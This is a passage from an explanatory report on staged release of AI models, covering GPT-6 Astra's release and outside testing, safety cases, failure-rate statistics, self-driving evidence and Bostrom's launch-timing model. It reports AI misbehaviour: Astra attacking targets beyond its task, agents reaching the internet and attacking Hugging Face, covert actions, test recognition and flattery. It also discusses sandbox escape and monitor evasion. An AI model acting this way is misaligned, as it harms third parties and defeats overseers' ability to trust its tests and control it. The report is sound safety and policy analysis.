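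OpenAI concluded that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm" and began the release on 3 September. Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* reports that ordinary users could have Astra review code for security problems but could not have it create exploits. A small group of testers received the advanced functions first, and vetted defenders in a programme called Daybreak Blue were to follow. OpenAI expected the safeguards to interrupt some legitimate work at first and planned to loosen them as it learned more. On 5 November, it announced a separate security model, GPT-6 Cyber.

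This arrangement lets a company decide separately whether to release each function. Everyone could use Astra to write essays without anyone having to show that its hacking abilities were safe for public use. But, as with GPT-5.5, the separation depends on how well refusals and classifiers block the restricted functions.

### What outsiders found

Several outside groups tested Astra before release. Besides Irregular, the non-profit SecureBio examined its biological abilities, and the company Gray Swan tested whether hidden instructions in documents or websites could take control of it. These groups measured what Astra could do and how well it resisted attack, but OpenAI decided whether the results were good enough.

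The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, published its findings on 28 September, more than three weeks after the release began. According to The Next Web, it had tested a pre-release version of Astra in a simulated environment with OpenAI's cybersecurity classifiers switched off. In more than a quarter of runs, Astra attacked targets outside its task without being asked. GPT-5.6 Sol did this much less often.

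This is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's finding that Astra stayed within its limits better than its predecessor. Both results could be accurate, since the tests used different situations and a model's trustworthiness can vary between them. The classifiers might also have stopped some of the attacks in ordinary use. But OpenAI had designed its best-known test around one past incident, and perfect behaviour there evidently did not carry over to a situation someone else designed. OpenAI had made a similar concession on 9 September, when it added to the system card that an absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings".

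The case suggests that, before public release, a company could require at least one outside group to test the model's alignment with tests the group designed itself. The company would also have to explain any conflict between those results and its own. This would take time, and outsiders can make mistakes too, but the disagreement over Astra would have come up while the model was still easy to hold back.

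### How a safety case works

A safety case sets out in writing a claim, the evidence for it, and an argument for why the evidence supports the claim. According to *Safety cases for frontier AI*, a company can use one to decide on internal use as well as public release.

Four thousand employees already use M, the fictional model introduced at the start of this report, and the company now wants to offer it to fifty vetted organisations. The company's main claim might be that M is acceptably safe for those organisations to use to repair their own software over the next three months. To support this claim, the company divides it into parts.

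| Part of the claim | Evidence | What would undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| Partners cannot use M to attack systems they do not own | Outside testers spent six weeks trying to get such help, and the company fixed the weaknesses they found | Someone finds a method that works for many kinds of request |
| Someone will stop M before it does serious damage | In replays of earlier incidents, the monitor alerted staff within minutes | M works on a partner's systems, where the monitor cannot see its actions |
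| Only approved people can use M | The company checks identities and requires secure logins | An approved contractor shares access with friends |

The argument has to connect the evidence to the new setting, and a careful reviewer would find a problem there. The monitor worked well inside the company because it could see everything M did, so the replays are much weaker evidence if partners run M on their own systems. Months of good behaviour among employees also add little support for the first part, because employees had little reason to misuse M and would have risked their jobs.

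The reviewer could still approve part of the step. The company could require partners to use M only on the company's servers, where the monitor covers it, and allow wider use after testing a new monitor. The evidence would support this narrower claim. A list of passed tests would probably not have revealed the problem, since M had passed every test on it.

### The critique by Feakins, Habli and Morgan

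Safety cases have a long history in other industries, and some safety specialists doubt that AI researchers have adopted the method properly. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) of the University of York argue that much of the work on frontier AI safety cases has significant limitations, and that its foundations need rethinking using established methods from safety engineering.

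Their definition of a safety case covers deployment "in a given context". This matters for a company that works in stages because each new stage changes who uses the model, what it can access and who monitors it. The company therefore cannot write one safety case for the model and simply carry it over from stage to stage.

Borrowing from older industries also has limits. An engineer can use the known properties of steel to argue that a bridge is safe, but a developer who argues that a model will not attack systems outside its task has to rely mostly on how it behaved in tests. As happened with Astra, that evidence can change quickly when someone else writes the test. A polished argument may even do harm if it makes weak evidence look stronger than it is.

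The best answer to that worry is that the evidence is thin whether or not anyone writes it down. A written case at least shows which step is weakest, so a critic can attack that step without guessing at the company's reasoning. This helps only if someone independent reads the case, because a safety case that only its authors see can easily become a list of reasons for a decision they have already made.

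OpenAI has moved in this direction. It said in November that its safety-case process requires stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training, and accepted that this would slow its releases.

### Criteria that outsiders can check and criteria that need judgement

Some conditions can be settled by a test. OpenAI says its new Control Room system can stop further output from research models within 35 seconds of an order to halt. An inspector could give the order and time the response. A test could also measure how often a model refuses a fixed set of requests, as long as the company has not trained the model on those requests. OpenAI took some care over this with Astra. It had an attacking model that it had not used in training write half the prompts in its main refusal tests.

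Other conditions depend on the company's judgement, such as whether safeguards "sufficiently minimize" a risk, whether the remaining risk is "within acceptable levels", and whether a model can attack "many" protected systems. Numbers could replace some of these words, but a company that had to reach a 95% refusal rate might concentrate on the kinds of request in the test and neglect the ones that matter more. Judgement also lets a company act on a warning that no test measures, such as the unease of the testers who tried the flattering version of GPT-4o.

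A reasonable compromise is to stop a model automatically if it scores above a fixed level or a serious incident occurs. People would then judge whether it could continue and publish their reasons. OpenAI's handling of Astra in August was close to this kind of automatic stop, because it tightened controls as soon as it could no longer rule out the Critical level.

Around the start of December 2026, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman proposed industry-wide limits. Under OpenAI's plan, a company would have to show it had adequate safeguards each time its models were about to pass a set capability level. The main measure, used alongside other evaluations, would be perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts the next part of a text.

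Perplexity is a precise number but hard to check. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that companies' figures are difficult to compare and that the measure misses improvements from step-by-step reasoning. TechCrunch noted that OpenAI had calculated its published figures with internal code, so outsiders could not verify them. The proposal also left open who would enforce the limits.

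For the first limit, OpenAI suggested judging the safeguards mainly by whether people can still monitor the models, because it had found that monitoring becomes harder as models improve. OpenAI released Astra even though it was harder to monitor than its predecessor. Such a rule might have given OpenAI a reason to wait, depending on where the limit was set and how much loss of monitoring it allowed.

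To judge such matters, outsiders need to see more than the finished model. In November, OpenAI signed agreements with the evaluators METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, they may receive access to checkpoints, training data, monitoring systems and OpenAI's researchers, depending on the evaluation. Apollo will examine whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether the safeguards would detect it. METR will assess alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and Transluce will look for gaps in the company's alignment tests.

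This gives the evaluators much closer access than testers get when they receive a model shortly before launch. They could challenge OpenAI's judgement as well as its measurements, particularly if they can publish a disagreement before the company decides.

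## How much evidence a limited stage can give

If a model works among staff and partners for months without a serious failure, even an evaluator with full access to the company's records can't be sure whether the model is safe or its failures are too rare to have appeared yet. Under certain assumptions, a simple calculation gives the highest failure rate still plausible after such a period.

### The rule of three

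Suppose that a model has a fixed probability p of failing seriously in any one session, and that sessions do not affect each other. The chance that one session is clean is 1 − p, so the chance that n sessions in a row are clean is (1 − p)^n. If p is high, a long clean run is very unlikely. By convention, statisticians rule out any value of p that would produce such a run less than 5% of the time. The highest value they cannot rule out is the one for which

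(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. For small values of p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

The rule of three gives a 95% upper bound of about 3/n on the failure rate after n sessions without a failure. The true rate may be much lower, or even zero, but those sessions alone can't show that.

Suppose that M, the fictional model from earlier, completes 10,000 clean sessions with its fifty outside partners. The bound is then 3 failures in 10,000 sessions. If the public would use M for a billion sessions a month, a failure rate at that bound would mean 3.6 million failures in the first year's 12 billion sessions. After a million clean sessions, the bound would still allow 36,000.

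The rule also assumes that someone notices every failure. If the company's monitoring catches only one failure in ten, 10,000 sessions with no alarms are compatible with a failure rate as high as 3 in 1,000, ten times the original bound.

### What tenfold growth gains

The company can do much better by expanding in steps. Suppose each stage has ten times as many sessions as the one before, and the company continues only if the whole stage was clean.

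| Clean sessions in the latest stage | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures at that rate in a stage ten times larger | Failures at that rate in 12 billion sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 3 in 10,000 | 30 | 3.6 million |
| 100,000 | 3 in 100,000 | 30 | 360,000 |
| 1 million | 3 in 1 million | 30 | 36,000 |
| 10 million | 3 in 10 million | 30 | 3,600 |
| 100 million | 3 in 100 million | 30 | 360 |
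| 1 billion | 3 in 1 billion | 30 | 36 |

The third column is the same in every row. If M really fails 3 times in 10,000 sessions, the company will almost certainly find out in the next stage, after an average of at most 30 failures instead of millions. If it stops at the first failure, it will find out sooner, after about 3,300 sessions on average. If each stage is only twice the size of the last, the maximum average falls from 30 failures to 6, but the company needs about twenty steps instead of about six to reach 12 billion sessions.

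Thirty failures may be acceptable if they are wrong or flattering answers. Even one irreversible harm, such as the theft of the weights, would be too many, so a stage with no observed failures can't justify the next one unless the developer also has other reasons to think the model is safe.

### How many miles a self-driving car needs

Self-driving cars are a good test of this reasoning because their failures are easy to count and can be compared with those of human drivers. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) calculated how far self-driving cars would have to drive to show that they were as safe as people. The American rate was 1.09 traffic deaths per 100 million miles. By the same calculation as the rule of three, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that its rate was no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average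 of 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

That is the best case, since one death along the way would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles. To measure the death rate to within 20%, instead of only showing that it is below a limit, researchers would need to observe about 96 deaths. If the cars were as safe as human drivers, this would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same hundred cars. It would take even longer if the cars were safer, because deaths would be rarer.

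Less severe harms are much easier to study. Human drivers have about 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, so a few million miles without one would be enough to show that self-driving cars match the human rate. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not "simply drive their way to safety" and that regulators needed rules that could change as experience grew.

### California's permits and the suspension of Cruise

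California requires a company to test its self-driving cars with a safety driver, then without one, before it applies to deploy them commercially, and each step needs a separate permit. Under the updated conditions announced on 28 April in the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), makers of ordinary cars must complete 50,000 miles in each testing phase, and makers of heavy vehicles 500,000. Both must also prepare a safety case. According to Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026), makers of heavy vehicles must complete at least 200,000 of their million test miles in California.

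These distances are far too short to show that a car is safe. Even if all 50,000 miles were free of crashes, by the rule of three the car's true rate could still be as high as 6,000 crashes per 100 million miles, more than thirty times the rate of reported crashes among human drivers. Deaths are much rarer than crashes, so this mileage cannot establish that the car's death rate is as low as that of human drivers. The mileage condition can catch a car with gross faults, but evidence of safety has to come mainly from design, simulation and the rest of the safety case.

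The DMV can also act after it grants a permit. It can limit how many cars a company runs, how fast they go, and where and in what weather they drive. It can revoke the permit if the cars pose an "unreasonable risk". Covington notes that the regulations do not define this term.

The California DMV used its earlier powers against Cruise, the self-driving company owned by General Motors. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The car hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over while she was trapped underneath, dragging her about 20 feet. On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's permits for deployment and driverless testing, and said the company had misrepresented safety information. Cruise could still test with safety drivers, so the suspension returned it to an earlier stage.

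Cruise's cars had driven millions of miles without a driver by then. That record could show how they handled ordinary traffic, but it gave very little evidence about how they would handle such an unusual sequence of events. The car's response to the initial collision was more revealing than the collision itself, and an engineer who only counted crashes would have missed the fault in that response.

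### Waymo's safety record

Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, has collected far more evidence. In September 2026, it reported on more than 270 million driverless miles in five metropolitan areas through June. It found 82% fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have had, and 95% fewer with serious injuries or deaths.

The more detailed data Waymo published for the period to March 2026 covers 220.6 million miles. Human drivers would have had about 50 crashes with a serious injury or death over that distance, and Waymo's cars had about three. A difference this large is unlikely to be due to chance.

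Waymo counts the crashes it has to report to the federal road safety regulator, whoever was at fault, and compares its crash rate with that of human drivers. It calculates the human rate from police reports and mileage estimates for the same counties, leaving out freeways and giving more weight to the areas where its own cars drive most. For injury crashes, it adjusts the human rate upward to account for the roughly one third that people do not report. Waymo publishes the data and has described its methods in peer-reviewed journals, so outsiders can repeat the analysis.

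The comparison is still imperfect. For example, it does not fully account for the time of day, and Waymo's cars sometimes drive empty, so fewer people could get hurt. The empty trips probably have a small effect, since crashes that set off an airbag fell by a similar amount and airbags work whether or not the car has passengers. Analysts have also pointed out that the cars drive only on city roads that Waymo has mapped beforehand (Quartz, 2026), so a regulator can't use the results to predict how the same cars would do on a country road in snow.

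Waymo's 270 million miles do not settle the question about deaths, even though the total is close to Kalra and Paddock's figure. Their figure applies only if there are no deaths in those miles and the car does not change. Waymo combines results from many software versions, and it does not publish a separate comparison for fatal crashes because it does not yet have enough miles for a statistically significant result.

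Waymo could not have gathered this evidence before deployment, because most of it came from carrying paying passengers. Waymo describes the crash data as "retrospective validation" and uses other methods to decide whether a new version is ready. Its record is a good argument for gradual expansion, since the company learned how safe its cars were while the fleet was still small compared with all traffic. An AI developer would find this harder to repeat, because there is no human benchmark for how often an assistant breaks out of its sandbox, and a popular model can reach more people in a week than Waymo's cars have carried in years.

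### Why testing alone can't prove extreme reliability

Engineers had this argument about aircraft software long before self-driving cars. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, trace the debate to a target of no more than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. By the rule of three, one aircraft would have to fly for three billion hours, or about 340,000 years, without such a failure to show that it met the target.

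In 1993, Littlewood and Strigini, and separately Butler and Finelli, argued that such testing was infeasible and that no statistical shortcut would avoid it. Littlewood and Strigini also considered what a clean record should mean to someone who starts with no opinion about a system. If that person treats all failure rates as equally plausible, then after t hours without failure, the chance of getting through another s hours is

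t / (t + s)

After a thousand hours without a failure, the chance of another thousand without one is therefore only one half. For a stage ten times as long as all past operation, the chance of no failures is 1 in 11, about 9%. Someone relying only on this record should expect a tenfold expansion to include at least one failure.

Butler and Finelli examined whether combining several imperfect systems could get around this limit. Suppose a model attempts something dangerous once in 1,000 sessions and a monitor misses one attempt in 1,000. Multiplying these rates to get one undetected attempt in a million sessions is valid only if the failures are independent. Butler and Finelli considered separately written programs that check each other, and found that experiments could not establish independence at such low failure rates. Bishop and colleagues similarly argue that engineers cannot estimate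 the effectiveness of a car's safety monitor separately from the car.

The same problem affects the layers of protection around an AI model. A disguised request that gets past a model's refusals may well get past its classifiers too, since both have to recognise what the user wants. A model that is good enough at hacking to break out of a sandbox may also be good enough to avoid the monitor. Extra layers are still worth having, but a developer can't multiply their error rates to work out how often all of them will fail together.

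### Building confidence from earlier safe operation

Companies expand new systems gradually despite these limits, so Bishop and colleagues asked how much confidence that practice can justify. They considered whether the system will get through the next period without a mishap, which is a more modest question than what its true failure rate is. A company only has to answer this for one stage at a time. They call the process "confidence bootstrapping" because a little confidence allows a little operation, which supports more confidence if it goes well.

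The method starts with prior confidence, the probability that the system has no dangerous fault, judged from its design and earlier tests. It then assumes the worst about any fault the system might have. A frequent fault would probably have appeared already, and a very rare one would probably stay hidden for longer, so the worst case lies between them.

Suppose the prior confidence is 90% and the next stage will involve five times as much operation as the past. The worst case turns out to be a fault that had about a 70% chance of staying hidden so far. The clean record makes such a fault slightly less likely, reducing its probability from 10% to

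(0.10 × 0.70) / (0.90 + 0.10 × 0.70) ≈ 7.2%

If the fault exists, its chance of staying hidden through the next stage is 0.70 to the fifth power, or about 17%, so it has an 83% chance of causing a mishap. The overall risk of a mishap is 83% of 7.2%, or about 6%. The company can therefore be 94% confident of a stage without a mishap, even on the most pessimistic assumption.

Bishop and colleagues calculated how much prior confidence a company needs for stages of different sizes:

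| Size of the next stage, compared with all past operation | Prior confidence needed for 90% confidence in a clean stage | For 95% | For 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fifth | 26% | 50% | 86% |
| The same | 67% | 82% | 96% |
| Five times | 84% | 92% | 98% |
| Ten times | 86% | 93% | 99% |
| A hundred times | 89% | 95% | 99% |

A clean record justifies more confidence in a small expansion than in a large one. If a company is only 50% sure beforehand that its system has no dangerous fault, a clean record can still make it 95% confident about a stage one fifth the size of its past operation. To be as confident about a stage ten times the size of its past operation, it needs to be 93% sure beforehand, so the clean record adds almost nothing.

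How long the evidence lasts also depends on how fast use grows. If the method allows five times as much operation as in the past and a fleet stays the same size, one clean year supports confidence in the next five. If the company adds vehicles at a constant rate, the same allowance runs out after about a year and a half. Software use can grow faster than any fleet. If use of a model grows tenfold every month, the allowance always runs out in about 23 days, however many clean months have already passed, because use grows as fast as the evidence does.

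### Where the prior confidence comes from

This method relies on a number that someone has to judge, and such judgements have been badly wrong. Bishop and colleagues mention the Ariane 5 rocket, whose first control system had passed expensive checks but was certain to destroy it. Their later paper, *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2024), cites the Boeing 737 MAX and the Fukushima nuclear plant.

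An example from Strigini (2025) shows how much a small doubt about certification matters. Suppose that 90% of newly certified airliner models have at most one accident in 10 million flights, but the other 10% have one in 100. A passenger on a new model, who can't tell which kind it is, faces a risk of about 1 in 1,000. Almost all of this risk comes from the chance that the certification was wrong, so making the good models even safer would barely change it.

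Good prior evidence can greatly reduce the amount of testing needed. For self-driving cars, Bishop and colleagues note that 69 million miles without a death could replace the 275 million, but only for someone already 90% confident that the cars were a hundred times safer than the target. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) similarly found that prior knowledge helps substantially but that some targets remain too high to verify in practice.

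It seems hard to justify 90% confidence that a frontier model has no dangerous fault. Anthropic's audits and OpenAI's tests of Astra missed serious misbehaviour that appeared elsewhere, and the failure rate of Astra's refusals does not appear to be near zero.

Bishop and colleagues also do not expect strong confidence that cars on public roads are completely free of faults. They suggest using confidence that the accident rate is below some small limit, which works as an approximation during early testing. In their example, a company has 80% confidence in such a limit and wants 90% confidence in each step, so each step can involve up to three times as much driving as all the earlier ones combined. The company could run one car in the first month, three in the second and nine in the third. It would then have 13 car-months of experience, enough to run the nine cars for about four more months.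 An AI company could plan how it adds its first internal users in the same way, but the approximation would fail long before public release.

### Whether the assumptions hold for AI models

All of these calculations treat each mile or session as a separate trial with the same chance of failure. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (Jones, 2025) quotes a message in which Strigini points out that Kalra and Paddock's argument assumes that neither the system nor the way people use it changes. This assumption is roughly true of a car that drives the same streets every day, but much less true of an AI model.

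Sessions with a model are often not independent. Every copy has the same weights, so whatever fools one copy will probably fool the rest. Copies can also influence one another, as OpenAI's agents did in the attack on Hugging Face. And if M's fifty partners each use it for one repetitive task, their 10,000 sessions may amount to little more than 50 different trials, for which the rule of three gives a bound of 6%. Even a thousand ten-minute sessions also can't show what a model does on the third day of a long task, when it may have forgotten its instructions.

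The rules fit even less well when people are trying to cause the failure, as attackers do when they search for a model's weaknesses. A safeguard may almost never fail for months, then fail almost every time for anyone who has read about a new jailbreak. A period with no recorded failures mostly shows that nobody has found a jailbreak yet, or that nobody has used one where the developer could see it. Developers can learn more by hiring skilled testers and recording how many hours they need to break the safeguard, although that figure will fall as attackers get better tools.

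Updates add another difficulty because, strictly, a new version of a model starts again at zero clean sessions. Waymo combines data from different software versions, arguing that research on other car safety features does the same. This is reasonable for measuring the overall effect of a technology but less useful for deciding whether to release the latest version. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes newer methods that carry some confidence over from one version to the next, for instance if engineers have good reason to believe that the change was an improvement. With AI models, that belief has proved unreliable, as OpenAI found when an update made GPT-4o flatter users.

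### Models that recognise tests

Unlike a car, a model may have evaluation awareness, meaning that it can recognise when it is being tested. If it behaves well when it recognises a test and worse when it does not, the tests it recognises provide no evidence about real use. Suppose M passes 10,000 tests but recognises 90% of them. Only the other 1,000 count, so the bound on its failure rate rises from 3 in 10,000 to 3 in 1,000. If M recognises all 10,000, the tests provide no bound.

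In 2025, Apollo Research and OpenAI trained OpenAI's o3 model to consider a set of rules against covert behaviour, such as hiding information from users, before it acted. In their tests, the share of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the model often wrote in its reasoning that it was probably being tested, and the researchers found evidence that this belief itself made covert behaviour less common. They could not rule out that some of the improvement came from the model getting better at recognising tests.

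That result makes it hard to interpret a fall in bad behaviour between two versions of a model, especially if the newer one shows more evaluation awareness, as GPT-6.2 Astra did. Researchers can try to correct for this by checking the model's written reasoning for signs that it recognised the test. But a model may recognise a test without writing that it has, and then researchers don't know how many of the 10,000 tests to discard.

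Real work is better evidence than a test in this respect, which is one of the strongest arguments for having an expansion stage. When an engineer asks M to repair a program, there is no test for M to recognise. The advantage is smaller if M can tell that it is in a closely monitored trial. It might then behave well with a company's staff and differently with the public, and internal sessions would not reveal the difference, however many went well.

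### Counting milder failures

A developer that can't wait for rare disasters can count milder failures that happen more often. For example, a few million miles of driving can provide useful evidence about injuries but almost none about deaths. An AI company could count the sessions in which a model tries to get around a restriction, whether or not it succeeds. If this happens once in 1,000 sessions, 10,000 sessions will produce about ten cases, which is enough to study what went wrong and to notice a large change in the next version.

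Bishop and colleagues discuss similar "leading indicators" for cars, such as near misses and moments when a human driver has to take over. The main difficulty is working out how these relate to accidents. For an AI model, the relationship may also change as the model improves. A weak model that tries to escape its sandbox usually fails and leaves obvious traces. A stronger one may try less often but succeed more often, so a drop in attempts would look like progress even as the risk rose.

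Even so, milder failures can reveal a danger that a clean record cannot. Weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, one OpenAI team saw agents reaching the internet. That was enough to show that the isolation did not work, however many tests had gone well.

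## How long to wait between stages

When a limited stage reveals a danger, the company has a reason to wait before starting the next one, but it must still decide how long. Waiting gives researchers time to lower the risk of the next stage, but it also delays the benefits. Waiting another month is worthwhile if it reduces the expected harm by more than the value of a month's use.

Suppose M, the fictional model from earlier, has a 4% chance of causing a $10 billion incident if the company releases it now. The expected harm is $400 million. Each month of further work would halve the chance, and the public would gain $60 million from each month of use. The first month of waiting would reduce the expected harm by $200 million and the second by $100 million, both more than the $60 million the public would forgo. The third would reduce it by only $50 million, so the company should release M after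 two months.

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) applies this kind of reasoning to the most extreme case, the launch of an AI far more capable than people. In this paper, Bostrom, a philosopher known for his work on the risk of human extinction, considers only the interests of people alive today.

### The choice between launching now and never launching

Bostrom starts with a choice between launching superintelligence immediately and never launching it. He assumes that people have 40 years left to live on average without it. If the launch succeeds, new medicine gives everyone the yearly death risk of a healthy 20-year-old, which implies a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If the launch fails, everyone dies at once. With a probability x of failure, launching raises life expectancy if

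(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This is true whenever x is below about 97%. The general version of the condition is

x < 1 − (q0 × m1) / (q1 × m0)

Here m0 is a person's yearly risk of death before the launch, and m1 is the risk after a successful one. If the yearly risk stays constant, life expectancy is 1 divided by that risk, so life expectancies of 40 and 1,400 years make m0 1/40 and m1 1/1,400. The weights q0 and q1 are the quality of life before and after. If they are equal, the limit is 1 − 40/1,400, or 97.1%. If life becomes twice as good, the limit rises to 98.6%.

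The limit is this high mainly because of the 1,400 years. If a successful launch added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33%. It is also high because the alternative is never launching. Someone who could launch more safely in a few years would have no reason to accept a 97% risk today.

### A rule for how long to wait

Bostrom's next model allows for waiting. The probability of catastrophe, P, falls at a constant rate r as safety research continues, while people keep dying of ordinary causes at the rate m0. For a person alive today, a little more waiting has three effects, expressed here in years of life gained or lost per year of waiting:

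- The launch becomes safer, which gains r × P / m1.
- The person lives through the waiting time, which gains 1.
- The person may die before the launch, which loses m0 × (1 − P) / m1.

The best time to launch is when the gains equal the loss. Solving for P gives

P = (m0 − m1) / (r + m0)

People should wait while the risk is above this value, then launch. This rule is the result in Bostrom's appendix, rearranged. If the risk starts at 20% and r is 0.5 a year, they should launch when the risk reaches 4.6%. The wait is ln(0.20/0.046) / 0.5, or about 2.9 years.

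Bostrom gives safety progress as a percentage cut in the risk each year, and an r of 0.5 corresponds to a cut of about 39%. His main table does not include that rate, but the rule reproduces the waits he gives for other rates:

| Yearly cut in the risk | Risk at which to launch | Wait if the risk starts at 5% | At 20% | At 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | None | None | None |
| 10% | 19% | None | 8 months | 9.4 years |
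| 50% | 3.4% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years |

One entry elsewhere in the table does not match the formula. For a starting risk of 95% and a yearly cut of 1%, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives 14.3 years, but the formula gives 31.4. The entry is probably a misprint, because it is the same as the one beside it.

The wait is short when progress in reducing the risk is very fast, because the work is soon done, and when it is very slow, because waiting achieves little. A short wait therefore does not mean that the launch is safe. For example, if launching has a 50% chance of killing everyone and waiting cuts that risk by 1% a year, the rule favours launching at once.

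The rule is a simplification. It assumes that everyone has the same life expectancy, that decision-makers know P and r, that r never changes, and that the launch is a single event.

It also assumes an enormous benefit, which makes it a poor guide to releasing a model like Astra. With the same 20% starting risk and an r of 0.5, a launch that added 20 years to people's lives would justify a wait of 5.1 years instead of 2.9. If it added only one year, the wait would be 10.3 years, by which time the risk would have fallen to about 0.1%. A company whose next stage offers modest benefits therefore has much less reason to launch while the risk is still serious. But if the chance of catastrophe is already below 0.1%, even a benefit of one year would justify launching immediately.

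### How preferences change the wait

Bostrom then varies his assumptions about what people value. In the basic model, a starting risk of 20% that falls by 10% a year gives a wait of about eight months. If people value each future year 3% less than the year before it, the wait grows to 2.6 years, because the distant benefits of success count for less. If life after the launch is also twice as good, the wait drops to zero. If people are also somewhat averse to gambling with their lives, the wait is 1.1 years.

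With a yearly cut of 50%, the same four versions give waits between 1.9 and 2.6 years. People with quite different values could therefore agree on roughly how long to wait if safety work is going well, but they could disagree about whether to wait at all if it is going slowly.

### Why a hold may help most once the system exists

Safety progress is unlikely to be constant, so Bostrom also divides the process into phases. Before a system exists, researchers have to work with theories and weaker systems. Once it exists, they can test it under restrictions, look for ways it fails, and use its abilities to speed up their work. Bostrom expects a burst of progress at this point, followed by slower progress as researchers run out of easy problems.

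In one of his scenarios, the system exists now and researchers reduce the risk at the rates below. The last column shows what would happen to a starting risk of 20%.

| Period | Yearly cut in the risk | Risk at the end |
|---|---|---|
| First 3.6 months | 70% | 13.9% |
| Next year | 25% | 10.5% |
| Next five years | 5% | 8.1% |
| After that | 2% | Falls slowly |

Bostrom finds that the best wait in this case is 1.3 years, which ends just as progress slows to 5% a year. Waiting five more years would lower the risk by only about 2.4 percentage points, and many people would die in the meantime. If the risk starts at 1%, it is best not to wait at all. At 5% the best wait is 3.6 months, and at 80% or more it is 6.3 years.

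The new tests that OpenAI built after using its long-running model internally give the idea some support. But progress could slow as systems improve, especially if they become harder to monitor, as Astra did. The rates in the table are Bostrom's illustrations, and nobody has measured the real ones.

Bostrom advises developers to reach the capability quickly, then be ready to slow down before full deployment, which he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In some of his scenarios, it is best to speed up development to reach the productive phase sooner. Suppose the system is five years away, the risk is 20%, and research before it arrives would cut that risk by 10% a year. If developers could bring the system forward to today, the best choice in Bostrom's model is to do so and then hold for 1.3 years. They would launch 3.7 years earlier than with no acceleration and no hold.

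That plan depends on the hold at the end. With the hold, the risk at launch is 10.5%. If the developers hurry and then skip the hold, the risk is 20%, compared with 11.8% if they had taken the five years and launched without a hold. A company that has just built the most valuable product in the world may find it very hard to leave it unused for more than a year.

### Holds that depend on test results

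A company can decide how long to hold a system as test results come in, instead of fixing the length in advance. In another version of the model, the decision-maker does not know the risk at first and treats seven levels, from 1% to 99%, as equally likely. Researchers run a new test each time they have reduced the risk by another fifth, and the system fails it with a probability equal to its current risk. The decision-maker launches early after a series of passes and waits longer after failures.

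Testing can lengthen or shorten the average wait. In one scenario it lengthens the wait from 3.9 to 5.1 years and lowers the average risk at launch from 22.9% to 20.6%. In another it shortens the wait from 6.3 to 4.2 years and raises the risk from 15.4% to 16.9%. Bostrom counts both as improvements, the second because it saves more than two years for a small increase in risk.

These tests are deliberately weak. A system with a 10% risk passes 90% of the time and one with a 20% risk passes 80% of the time, so a single pass does little to distinguish them. The tests are better at identifying very dangerous systems, though Bostrom's calculation leaves out evaluation awareness.

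This version matches how gates work better than a fixed date does. It also shows why a company should decide beforehand which results would extend a hold. As Bostrom notes, testing is useful only if decision-makers are willing to act on the results.

### How a pause could do harm

Bostrom warns that a badly designed pause could be worse than none. If it comes too early, people may decide it was pointless and refuse a later one that would have done more good. Work may move to less careful developers, to secret projects or to the military. Chips and algorithms may keep improving in the meantime, so that AI advances suddenly when the pause ends.

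A temporary pause could also become permanent. Bostrom compares this to a swimmer who intends to get into cold water but keeps deciding to wait a little longer. A pause with a stated condition for restarting is less likely to become permanent, although the people in charge could still change the condition.

Bostrom does not estimate how likely any of these harms are, so his list is more useful for designing a pause than for deciding whether pauses do more harm than good. Most of the harms concern long pauses that governments impose. A company that holds back its own model for a few months needs no new enforcement agency and is unlikely to end AI development permanently.

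### Gradual adoption when society learns over time

Bostrom mostly treats the launch as a single event, but economists have studied how fast a new technology should spread. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2023) model an economy with many sectors that can adopt a productive technology with uncertain dangers. They find that adoption should be gradual and "convex" (slow at first and faster later).

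The result depends on the model's assumption that society learns about the danger over time, however many people use the technology. Society can therefore learn by waiting, without exposing anyone to harm, which favours delay. Delay is especially valuable if the damage would be irreversible, because what society learns afterwards cannot undo it.

Acemoglu and Lensman also find that a technology that promises faster growth should spread more slowly if the damage it could do grows in proportion to its productivity. The published version of *Regulating Transformative Technologies* limits this finding to cases where the damage is large.

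Firms that do not pay for all the damage they cause will not choose the best pace on their own. A single rule for every sector helps but is generally not enough. Quartz's *The economic case for slowing down AI* reports that the economists it covers tentatively favour a tax on machine learning combined with restrictions on particular sectors.

The conclusion can change if society learns about a technology mainly by using it. In a later economic model, Gans found that this kind of learning can justify faster adoption, provided that adoption is reversible. AI developers are often in this position, since some of the failures described earlier appeared only in real use. But adoption is not reversible once a model's weights are published, or when it causes a catastrophe that a rollback can't repair.

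### Compulsory trials and liability

*Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) considers learning from use more directly, in a model with two periods. In the first, a developer can release an AI system to everyone or to a limited number of users. In the second, it can expand the release or withdraw the system, based on what it learned.

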